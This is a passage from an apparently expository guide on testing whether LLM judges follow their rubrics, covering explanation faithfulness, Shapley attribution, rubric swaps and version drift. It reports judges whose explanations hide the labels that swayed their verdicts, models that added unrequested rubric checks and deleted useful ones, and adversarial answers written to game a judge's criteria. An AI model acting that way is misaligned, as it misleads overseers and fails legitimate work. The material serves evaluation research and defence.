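At least 74% of Qwen's verdicts changed when the education labels were swapped, and only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. A faithful explanation can leave out a label that made no difference, but at least 61% of Qwen's explanations left out one that decided the verdict. With only 100 pairs, some of the smallest shifts in the table could be due to chance.

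On factual questions, Qwen mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and Gemma in 46%. The other four judges never mentioned it, although the shift was 30 points for GPT-4o and 37 for Llama. A mention doesn't prove influence either. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations on factual questions, but the shift was only 3 points.

Some of the labels were relevant. A factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge could reasonably prefer the newer one, though it should give that as its reason. The stories are the cleaner test. The judge also had to state its choice first and then give a brief reason, which left little room to list everything that mattered. These models are old by late 2026, and the results may not apply to judges that reason before they answer.

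A judge's reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal what influenced its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges that their scores could lead to the evaluated model's retraining, shutdown or wider release, and found no mention of this in 4,560 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1-32B. But the average effect on its verdicts was only 2 to 3 points, and the researchers relied on a keyword search to find mentions. The keywords included "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear by chance in thousands of traces about harmful requests, so a count of zero suggests that the search may have malfunctioned.

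### Does the critique support the verdict?

An evaluator can also check whether a judge's critique supports its verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, GPT-OSS-120B audited the critiques of two smaller judges, using the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict. It counted a pass as consistent only if the critique supported every part of the criterion, and a fail as consistent if the critique identified at least one part that was missing, contradicted or insufficiently supported. It counted critiques too vague to support the verdict as inconsistent.

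In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict were more consistent with it than critiques written before it, even though the later critiques couldn't have influenced the verdict. This makes sense because a judge that has already given its verdict only has to find support for it.

The rules also make some verdicts easier to support than others. A judge that fails every answer only has to find one gap in each, so it could be highly consistent without grading anything properly. Inconsistency is more informative, because if an answer meets every part of a criterion according to the critique but the verdict is a fail, at least one of the two is wrong and a person should review the case.

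When a judge writes its critique before its verdict, an evaluator can replace the critique with one that reaches the opposite conclusion and check whether the verdict changes. If it doesn't, the judge probably wasn't relying on the critique. If it does, the critique affects the verdict but may still misrepresent the rubric or the answer. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites several studies that found models rely on their written reasoning to different degrees.

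In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) use the term "rationalization bias" for persuasive explanations that cite features that didn't cause the decision. They tested judges on pairs of summaries with no labels, true labels, false labels, or badges that sounded credible but carried no information. When false labels left the verdict unchanged, they also measured how much the explanation changed. If a judge gives new reasons for the same verdict on the same texts, at least one of its explanations is probably incomplete or wrong. But explanations also vary between identical runs, so this measure needs a baseline from repeated runs, as flip rates do.

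Tapwal and colleagues' remedy divides the judge's work into three turns. The judge first writes notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then scores each summary using only those notes, which it can no longer edit, and finally ranks the summaries. They report that this made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. Like the checks on quotations in RULERS, the method makes the evidence easier to inspect, but it can't guarantee that the judge selects evidence fairly, because a judge that already favours one summary may write more generous notes about it.

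### Dividing a verdict among several checks

A faithful explanation can still be incomplete when an answer fails for several independent reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that if a request is denied for two independent reasons and the explanation gives only one, fixing that one still leaves the request denied. When a program combines separate yes-or-no checks into a verdict, responsibility for the verdict can be divided exactly among the checks.

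Suppose a refund email must state the amount (check A), give the payment date (check B) and apologise (check C), and it fails if any answer is no. A company sends an email that apologises but gives neither the amount nor the date. The verdict under each possible subset of the rubric is:

| Checks in the rubric | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | Pass |
| A | Fail |
| B | Fail |
| C | Pass |
| A and B | Fail |
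| A and C | Fail |
| B and C | Fail |
| A, B and C | Fail |

The three checks can be added one at a time in six orders, and in each order exactly one check turns the pass into a fail. That check is A in three orders, B in three and C in none. The Shapley value, used in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors, is a check's average contribution over all the orders. Here it is 1/2 each for A and B, and 0 for C.

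*Rubrics Carry the Standard* proves that nobody has to work through the subsets when an answer must pass every check:

Shapley value of a failed check = 1 ÷ (number of failed checks)

Passed checks get a share of zero. The other shares count as credit if the answer is flawed and as blame if it is correct. A check has a unique catch when it is the only one that fails a flawed answer. Neither A nor B has one in the example, so the bad email would still fail if either check were removed, but it would pass if both were.

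The paper used these measures to study what happens when a model revises a rubric without human labels. The main test had 108 security reports on 12 invented cloud systems, and 36 of the reports were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 revised a hand-written rubric for four rounds, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Some of the new checks required advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task. The 40 checks that Opus added accounted for the equivalent of 19.3 of the 34 correct reports that failed, and checks that it rewrote accounted for the rest.

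Across 12 series of revisions, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a problem that no other check caught, and only 2 had helped to wrongly fail a correct report. The paper concludes that models remove useful checks and keep harmful ones. The claim that they remove useful checks is well supported, though all 12 series began with the same two rubrics, so the total may count some checks more than once. The claim that they keep harmful checks has weaker support because the original rubrics wrongly failed few of the 36 correct reports. One failed 1 and the other failed 6.

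The credit a check receives also depends on which flaws the labelled examples contain. One useful check tested whether a report covered every other weakness in the system, but each system had only one example of the kind of omission this check was meant to catch. When the researchers held that example out for testing, the check appeared to catch nothing that other checks missed, and a safeguard based on Shapley values allowed models to delete it. A second safeguard, which froze checks that came from people or labelled examples, prevented most of these deletions.

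Shapley attribution shows exactly how the checks produced the verdict, but it takes the judge's answer to each check as given. If the judge marks the amount as missing because of the email's tone, the method still attributes the effect to check A. It also assumes that the answer to one check doesn't depend on the other checks in the prompt, which was roughly true here. Moving a check to a shorter or longer list changed 2.1% to 3.5% of answers, while rerunning the same rubric changed 0% to 3.2%.

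If a judge returns only an overall verdict, an evaluator would have to rerun it under every subset of the rubric to see which criteria decided that verdict. With ten criteria, that takes 1,024 prompts per answer. Removing one criterion at a time takes only 11, but it would miss both A and B in the refund email, because the one left in is enough for a fail. Swapping in a rubric that requires a different verdict avoids this problem.

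### Predicting verdicts from criterion scores

Another approach is to collect many verdicts and fit a statistical model that predicts them from scores on each criterion. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* did this for 13 judges of code, using about 500 pairs of answers each from code completion, code editing and chat. A language model and three engineers described how the answers differed in a sample of pairs, and a language model merged these descriptions into a list of criteria. GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on each criterion, giving 1 if answer B was better, −1 if answer A was better and 0 if they were equal.

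The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each judge's choices and another to the developers' choices:

log(probability of choosing B ÷ probability of choosing A) = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …

Here s₁ is the pair's score on the first criterion and b₁ is that criterion's coefficient. If b₁ is 0.7 and the other scores stay the same, the odds of choosing B are about twice as high when B is better on the first criterion as when the answers are tied on it.

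The judges as a group differed significantly from developers on eight criteria. In chat, they gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the user's problem. In completion and editing, they gave less weight to explicit, clear code. These results can reveal preferences missing from the judges' explanations, but they don't show whether the judges followed a rubric, because the judges never received these criteria. Their prompts for completion and chat listed factors to consider, such as relevance, accuracy and style.

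Coefficients are hard to interpret when criteria are correlated. Suppose the answer with more comments also gets the higher clarity score in every pair. Coefficients of 2 for comments and 0 for clarity would predict exactly the same verdicts as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, so the data can't show which criterion affected the verdicts. Real criteria usually overlap only partly, but if two criteria favor the same answer in 95% of 500 pairs, only the other 25 pairs can separate their effects, and a few unusual verdicts could change the result. A factor left out of the regression can also distort the coefficients. If a judge prefers long answers and long answers handle more errors, error handling may get a large coefficient even if it has no effect on the verdicts.

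Differences between coefficients can also come from inconsistent verdicts. Suppose a judge chooses the answer that is better on some criterion 88% of the time, which gives a coefficient of about 2. If half of its verdicts became random, it would choose that answer 69% of the time, and the coefficient would fall to 0.8, even though its priorities hadn't changed. Many of the 13 judges had strong position bias, which could have a similar effect. Judges may therefore seem to undervalue some criteria only because their verdicts are erratic. Comparing the relative sizes of a judge's own coefficients would reduce this problem.

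For the completion data, the researchers kept only cases where the developer chose the second suggestion, to exclude people who accepted the first without reading further. Because the developers' choice is always the same, a regression can estimate their preferences only if it omits the constant b₀ or adds a mirrored copy of each pair.

Regression can also predict the overall verdict from the judge's own criterion scores, as in the schematic adherence check described earlier. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* attributes whatever the scores fail to predict to factors outside the rubric, but that remainder also includes random variation. Accurate prediction doesn't prove adherence either, because a judge could form a general impression first and then score every criterion to match it. The criterion scores would then predict the verdict almost perfectly.

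### Looking inside the model

People who grade essays often let a general impression colour their scores on separate qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, found something similar inside language models. They studied 25 open models scoring responses from a Taiwanese test of English writing. They had another model rewrite good responses to worsen one quality, such as grammar or vocabulary, and two trained raters checked the results. They then compared each scoring model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it reads) on the good and worsened versions. The average difference for each quality gave them a direction for that quality.

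In the two longer writing tasks, the directions were partly distinct, so the models represented the qualities somewhat separately. The researchers then changed the activations along one direction while the model scored a worsened response. If the model used grammar as a separate criterion, the grammar direction should have had the largest effect on responses with worsened grammar. But the matching direction had only about 2% more effect than a mismatched one, and its advantage was not detectable in any of the 10 comparisons that the researchers could test reliably.

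This is good evidence that a criterion can be recognisable inside a model without having its own influence on the score. It is weaker evidence about the judges people use, because all 25 models had at most about 10 billion parameters and none had been trained to follow instructions. Each direction also came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found directions associated with biased scoring and could make judges more or less biased by changing activations along them. The paper rightly notes that this doesn't prove the judge normally reaches its scores through those directions. *Beyond Scores* (2026) traces more directly where a judge of summaries forms its rating. The researchers run the judge on a good summary and on a damaged one, then copy activations from the first run into one part of the second. They measure how much of the original rating returns:

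Effect = (rating after copying − rating of damaged summary) ÷ (rating of good summary − rating of damaged summary)

An effect of 1 restores the original rating, and an effect of 0 leaves the damaged rating unchanged. This experiment changes the summary, so it traces how the judge processes the material rather than how it uses the rubric. To study the rubric, researchers could keep the summary fixed, run the judge under two rubrics that require different verdicts, and copy activations between those runs. This would work only on judges whose verdict changes with the rubric, because otherwise there would be no difference in ratings to trace.

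## How should a judge be tested before its verdicts are used?

An evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals to find out whether a judge's verdicts change with its rubric. The procedure has six steps, and each helps rule out a different explanation for the verdicts. Every run should use the model version, prompt format and temperature that the judge will use once deployed. The test should average over answer orders only if the deployed judge will too.

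| Step | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect items on which the rubric and the judge's prior disagree | The judge is right only because its prior matches the rubric |
| 2. Repeat the unchanged prompt | Later changes in the verdict are random |
| 3. Remove the rubric | The judge would give the same verdicts without it |
| 4. Paraphrase the rubric | Any edit to the rubric changes the verdict |
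| 5. Swap in a rubric with a different meaning | The judge ignores what the rubric requires |
| 6. Edit the answer | The rubric's wording alone decides the verdict |

### Preparing for the swap

To find conflicts, the evaluator runs the judge without a rubric on labelled items and keeps those where its verdict differs from the label. A single run also picks up random slips. Suppose the judge's prior matches the rubric on 900 of 1,000 items, and 5% of verdicts are slips. One run would select 95 of the 100 real conflicts, plus 45 items where the judge slipped. The judge would get most of those 45 right on the next run, and the rubric would appear to have corrected them. Taking the majority of three runs cuts the false conflicts to about 7.

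The second step measures how often the judge's verdicts change when the same run is repeated. The evaluator chose the conflicts because the judge gets them wrong without a rubric, so the run without a rubric should also include a random sample of items. Removing the rubric can improve a judge's accuracy. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge predicted human preferences less accurately with one of their rubrics than with none.

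A program can catch some faulty paraphrases. Bellibatlu and colleagues check automatically that both wordings ask for the same set of answers, that neither reverses the meaning of an answer such as "yes", that both use the vocabulary of the same task, and that they aren't near-duplicates. These checks can't detect a small shift in threshold, such as from "accurate" to "completely accurate", so people still need to compare the wordings that pass.

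### Building a valid swap

A valid swap changes what the rubric requires, keeps the question and answer the same, and has a known correct verdict under both versions. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) offers a useful way to track these changes. It trains models on pairs of prompts that differ in one fact, such as a patient's age. A language model changes the fact, adjusts only the criteria that depend on it, and copies the others word for word. It then labels each criterion as unchanged, having a new target, having a new weight, no longer applicable, or newly applicable.

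Fan and Yoon change the fact in the question, so a judge could respond to the change from its own medical knowledge without using the rubric. When their method is adapted into a rubric swap to test a judge, the changed fact should appear only in the rubric.

For example, a shop's assistant might tell a customer that her 18-month-old laptop is under warranty. The reply explains how to send the laptop in for free, says that the repair takes ten days, and is polite. The warranty lasts two years in the original rubric and one year in the swapped rubric.

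| Criterion | Label | Points earned, two-year warranty | Points earned, one-year warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether the laptop is covered | New target | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Explains free shipping | No longer applicable | 2 of 2 | – |
| Gives the repair time | New weight | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| States the price of the repair | Newly applicable | – | 0 of 2 |
| Is polite | Unchanged | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
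| Total | | 8 of 8 | 2 of 7 |

With a pass mark of 50%, the correct overall verdict changes from pass to fail. If the judge marks criteria individually, its verdicts on politeness and repair time should stay the same. If a program adds up the points, changing the weight tests only the program, so this method tests the judge only when the judge produces the overall verdict itself, as in Uyar's biography task.

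This example changes four criteria at once, which is realistic but makes a failure hard to explain. Swaps that change only one are better for diagnosis. Both kinds need exact wording, because a reply can fail both a criterion and its opposite.

People should confirm the correct verdicts. Ideally, three people grade the answer under each rubric without knowing which version is the original, and the evaluator keeps the swap only if they agree on both verdicts. Chen and colleagues also used models from three different families to write, check and judge their edits. Otherwise, the test could measure whether a judge shares another model's mistakes. The size of an edit doesn't predict its effect. Chen and colleagues note that changing two words can reverse the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph may leave it the same.

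### A worked example with 200 swaps

In this invented example, a judge gives the correct verdict under both rubrics in 148 of 200 swaps, so its sensitivity is 74%. The 95% confidence interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 200) = 0.74 ± 0.06

or about 68% to 80%. With 50 swaps, the margin would be 12 points either way, and with 800 it would be 3, because halving the margin takes four times as many swaps.

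The formula assumes that the swaps are independent. If the evaluator wrote only 20 pairs of rubrics and applied each pair to ten answers, one confusing rubric could cause ten failures. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same pair, the 200 swaps would give about as much information as 71 independent swaps (200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2)), and the interval would widen to roughly 64% to 84%. Writing more rubrics is therefore usually better than collecting more answers for each.

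The evaluator also needs items with edits that should not change the verdict. The table compares the judge with two imaginary judges that get every original verdict right. One reverses its verdict after any edit, and the other never changes it.

| Judge | 200 swaps that should change the verdict | 200 edits that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Judge being tested | 148 correct (74%) | 186 correct (93%) |
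| Always reverses | 200 correct (100%) | 0 correct |
| Never changes | 0 correct | 200 correct (100%) |

The judge that always reverses its verdict would look best on the swaps alone. No real judge behaves exactly like this, because it sees one prompt at a time and doesn't know that anyone has edited the rubric. But a judge can do something similar by reacting to the rubric's general tone, as the judges in the strict-to-lenient test may have done. Paraphrases won't expose this if they keep the same tone. The evaluator should therefore also include swaps that leave the correct verdict on an answer unchanged. For example, changing a one-year warranty to a two-year warranty doesn't affect whether a six-month-old laptop is covered.

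Sorting the 52 failed swaps by type can show why the judge failed. Suppose the judge gave its prior's favoured verdict under both rubrics in 44 of them, gave the opposite verdict under both in 6, and got both verdicts backwards in 2. Random misreading would make the first two counts about equal, so 44 against 6 suggests that the prior is overriding the rubric.

The report should give separate results for repeat-run disagreement, accuracy without the rubric, invariance, sensitivity, and the judge's response to edited answers. A combined figure like the Policy Invariance Score can hide which part failed, whatever its weights. Chen and colleagues sensibly set a minimum level of invariance in advance and treat the sensitivity of any judge below it as uninterpretable.

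### Editing the answer

A judge can respond to its rubric and still take too little account of the answer. Fan and Yoon tested this on 1,000 replies that a model wrote during training and a judge marked as correct. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each reply. In one, it removed everything that met a particular criterion but kept the general remarks, and in the other, it removed general remarks but kept the required content.

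| Judge | Criterion still passed, required content removed | Criterion still passed, general remarks removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The control in the last column makes this a good design because it shows how often a pass disappears just because the reply is shorter. Removing the required content lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 points more than removing general remarks did. But the replies came from a model being trained to score well with this kind of judge, so they may contain more empty reassurance than most. A model also made the deletions, so some of the required content may have remained.

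Vague criteria could explain some of the remaining passes. In one case, the rubric required the reply to ask where the patient lived. The reply said only that guidelines differ by region, and the judge passed it. That would be a mistake if the criterion says "asks for the patient's location" but defensible if it says "considers the patient's location". Before blaming the judge, the evaluator should check whether people would also fail the edited reply under the criterion's exact wording.

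### Available tools

Two existing tools automate parts of this procedure. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library from the RAND Corporation. PReMISE, developed at Amazon, tests sets of reusable rubrics by measuring how judges behave when using them.

| | Judge Reliability Harness | PReMISE |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The answer's correctness, layout, wording and length; an agent's transcript | The rubric's wording, the judge model, and whether there is a rubric; it also writes answers designed to exploit a criterion |
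| What it reports | Share of verdicts matching the expected label in each test, confidence intervals, cost | Quality of the rubric's design, consistency, agreement between judges, accuracy on human preferences, success rate of exploits |
| What it leaves out | Any change to the rubric | A rubric swap that reverses the correct verdict |

Both also repeat unchanged prompts. Together they cover much of the procedure, but neither includes a rubric swap. A judge could therefore do well on both without showing that it responds when the rubric's meaning changes.

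The harness lets people accept, correct or reject each edited item. This proved necessary for agent transcripts, where reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 that a model had edited to break the rubric. But most of the published tests used only 10 to 16 items. On a 10-item test, a judge that gets 7 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The student essay results in Dev and colleagues' study don't support their conclusion that changes in layout do more damage than changes in meaning or wording. The judges matched the expected score on an average of 42.5% of essays after layout changes and 37.5% when nothing had changed, so they were inaccurate whatever the layout. Comparing each verdict after a change with the same judge's verdict on the original would have separated inaccuracy from instability.

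PReMISE's flip rates of 14% to 38% are not comparable with the repeat-run disagreement in other studies, because PReMISE runs each comparison five times and counts a flip if even one run differs from the majority. A judge that gives its usual verdict 95% of the time would have a flip rate of about 23% on this measure, although two of its runs would disagree only 9.5% of the time.

PReMISE's most distinctive test is adversarial. For each criterion, one model writes 500 answers that try to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and a third model checks whether those that get at least 7 violate the intent. With the rubrics PReMISE derived from human preferences, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria to close loopholes reduced this to 36.0%, with little loss of agreement between judges. Human reviewers agreed with only 72.7% of the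 violations the third model reported, so the true success rates could be considerably lower.

### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to one version of a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They measured the average score shift, in standard deviations, and how much of the top-scoring 30% changed.

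| New version | Average shift | Share of top 30% replaced | Change beyond repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

Mistral has the highest replacement rate, but much of its top group also changed when the same version scored the proposals again. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so small random differences could decide which ones ranked highest. Gemma's average score barely changed, yet its update had the largest effect on the selection because it became stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. That may be an improvement, but it means new scores can't be compared with old ones.

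Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new version goes into use:

1. If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good proposals from flawed ones, don't use the new version.
2. If rankings change more between versions than between repeat runs, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. If only the average has moved and more than 10% of items cross the pass mark, adjust the scores.

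The order of the checks makes sense, because no adjustment can restore differences that no longer appear in a judge's scores. The thresholds are less certain, since the researchers chose them after seeing some of the data. Under the second check, even Qwen's update requires rescoring, although Zhang and Yang describe it mainly as a shift in the average.

Newer versions aren't reliably better judges either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive MiniMax releases. Only Qwen3's step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain.

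The evaluator should repeat the procedure whenever the model version, judge prompt, rubric, score format or type of material changes. Results can depend on the prompt and material as well as the version. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of the new Mistral version's scores, and its scores on code reviews still separated good work from bad. Zhang and Yang's check can't replace the rubric swap, because a new version could keep the same average and ranking under the old rubric but respond less to a new one.

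Providers sometimes update a model without telling users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) detects this by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Those items never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of trials where nothing had changed, because each repetition was another chance for a false alarm. Li instead treats the evidence as winnings from a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the chance that the winnings ever reach 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks.

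Li's method caught a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trials. That is a large change for a silent update, so smaller changes could take much longer to detect. The average gap could also stay the same while the judge became less responsive to its rubric. Adding some rubric swaps to the fixed set would help catch that problem.

### Reliability of a single verdict

A judge with a sensitivity of 74% could follow one kind of criterion every time and another kind never, so 74% isn't necessarily its chance of following the rubric on any particular item. Neither repeated runs nor a panel of judges will expose a mistake that they all share.

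*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives each verdict from a panel of judges a risk score without using human labels. The score rises when the panel has no clear preference, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit the pattern of the other judges, and when changes such as reversing the answer order are likely to affect the verdict. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot replies, the panel's majority was wrong on 34.3% of all items but only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Selecting the half with the lowest average uncertainty across the panel instead gave an error rate of 22.9%, so this much simpler measure provided most of the benefit.

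Even in the low-risk half, about one verdict in five had an error. If individual verdicts matter, as when they decide who passes an exam, a person should review the risky ones and a random sample of the others. The sample has to be reasonably large, because finding no mistakes in 60 verdicts is still consistent with a true error rate of about 5%.

### Artificial rubrics and human disagreement

Rubrics written for a test may be clearer or stranger than those in use. A judge might follow an obviously reversed rubric but miss a small amendment to a familiar one, as some safety judges did. Artificial test material can also make the effect of a model update look larger or smaller than it is. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma's update looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a small set that included proposals chosen as clearly good or flawed, but only 0.11 stricter on the larger pool. For the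 update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, 12.5% of items crossed the pass mark in the small set, compared with 33% in the larger pool. An organisation's past amendments to its own rubric are probably the best source of realistic rubric swaps.

People also disagree about what a rubric means. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes an answer on a Thai bar exam that left out a legal citation. Three examiners and three LLM judges all noticed the omission, but one examiner gave the answer a low mark, the other two a high mark, and the LLM judges a mark in between. The marking rules didn't specify how to treat an answer like this. The same LLM judge would look more or less accurate depending on which examiner's reading became the answer key.

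*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that many items, including ones about toxicity, helpfulness and factual accuracy, have several defensible ratings. Raters also sometimes depart from the rubric's text. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, graders applying the criterion "understandable" were instructed not to consider whether a response was well formed, but the raters still failed responses that contradicted themselves. No judge got more than 8 of the 23 cases that the raters failed right, and some of the apparent errors may have come from following the criterion as written.

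When reviewers disagree about a swap, dropping it gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than real grading. It's better to keep these swaps in a separate group and record every verdict the reviewers considered defensible. If they keep disagreeing about the same rubric clause, the organisation should rewrite it before testing the judge again.
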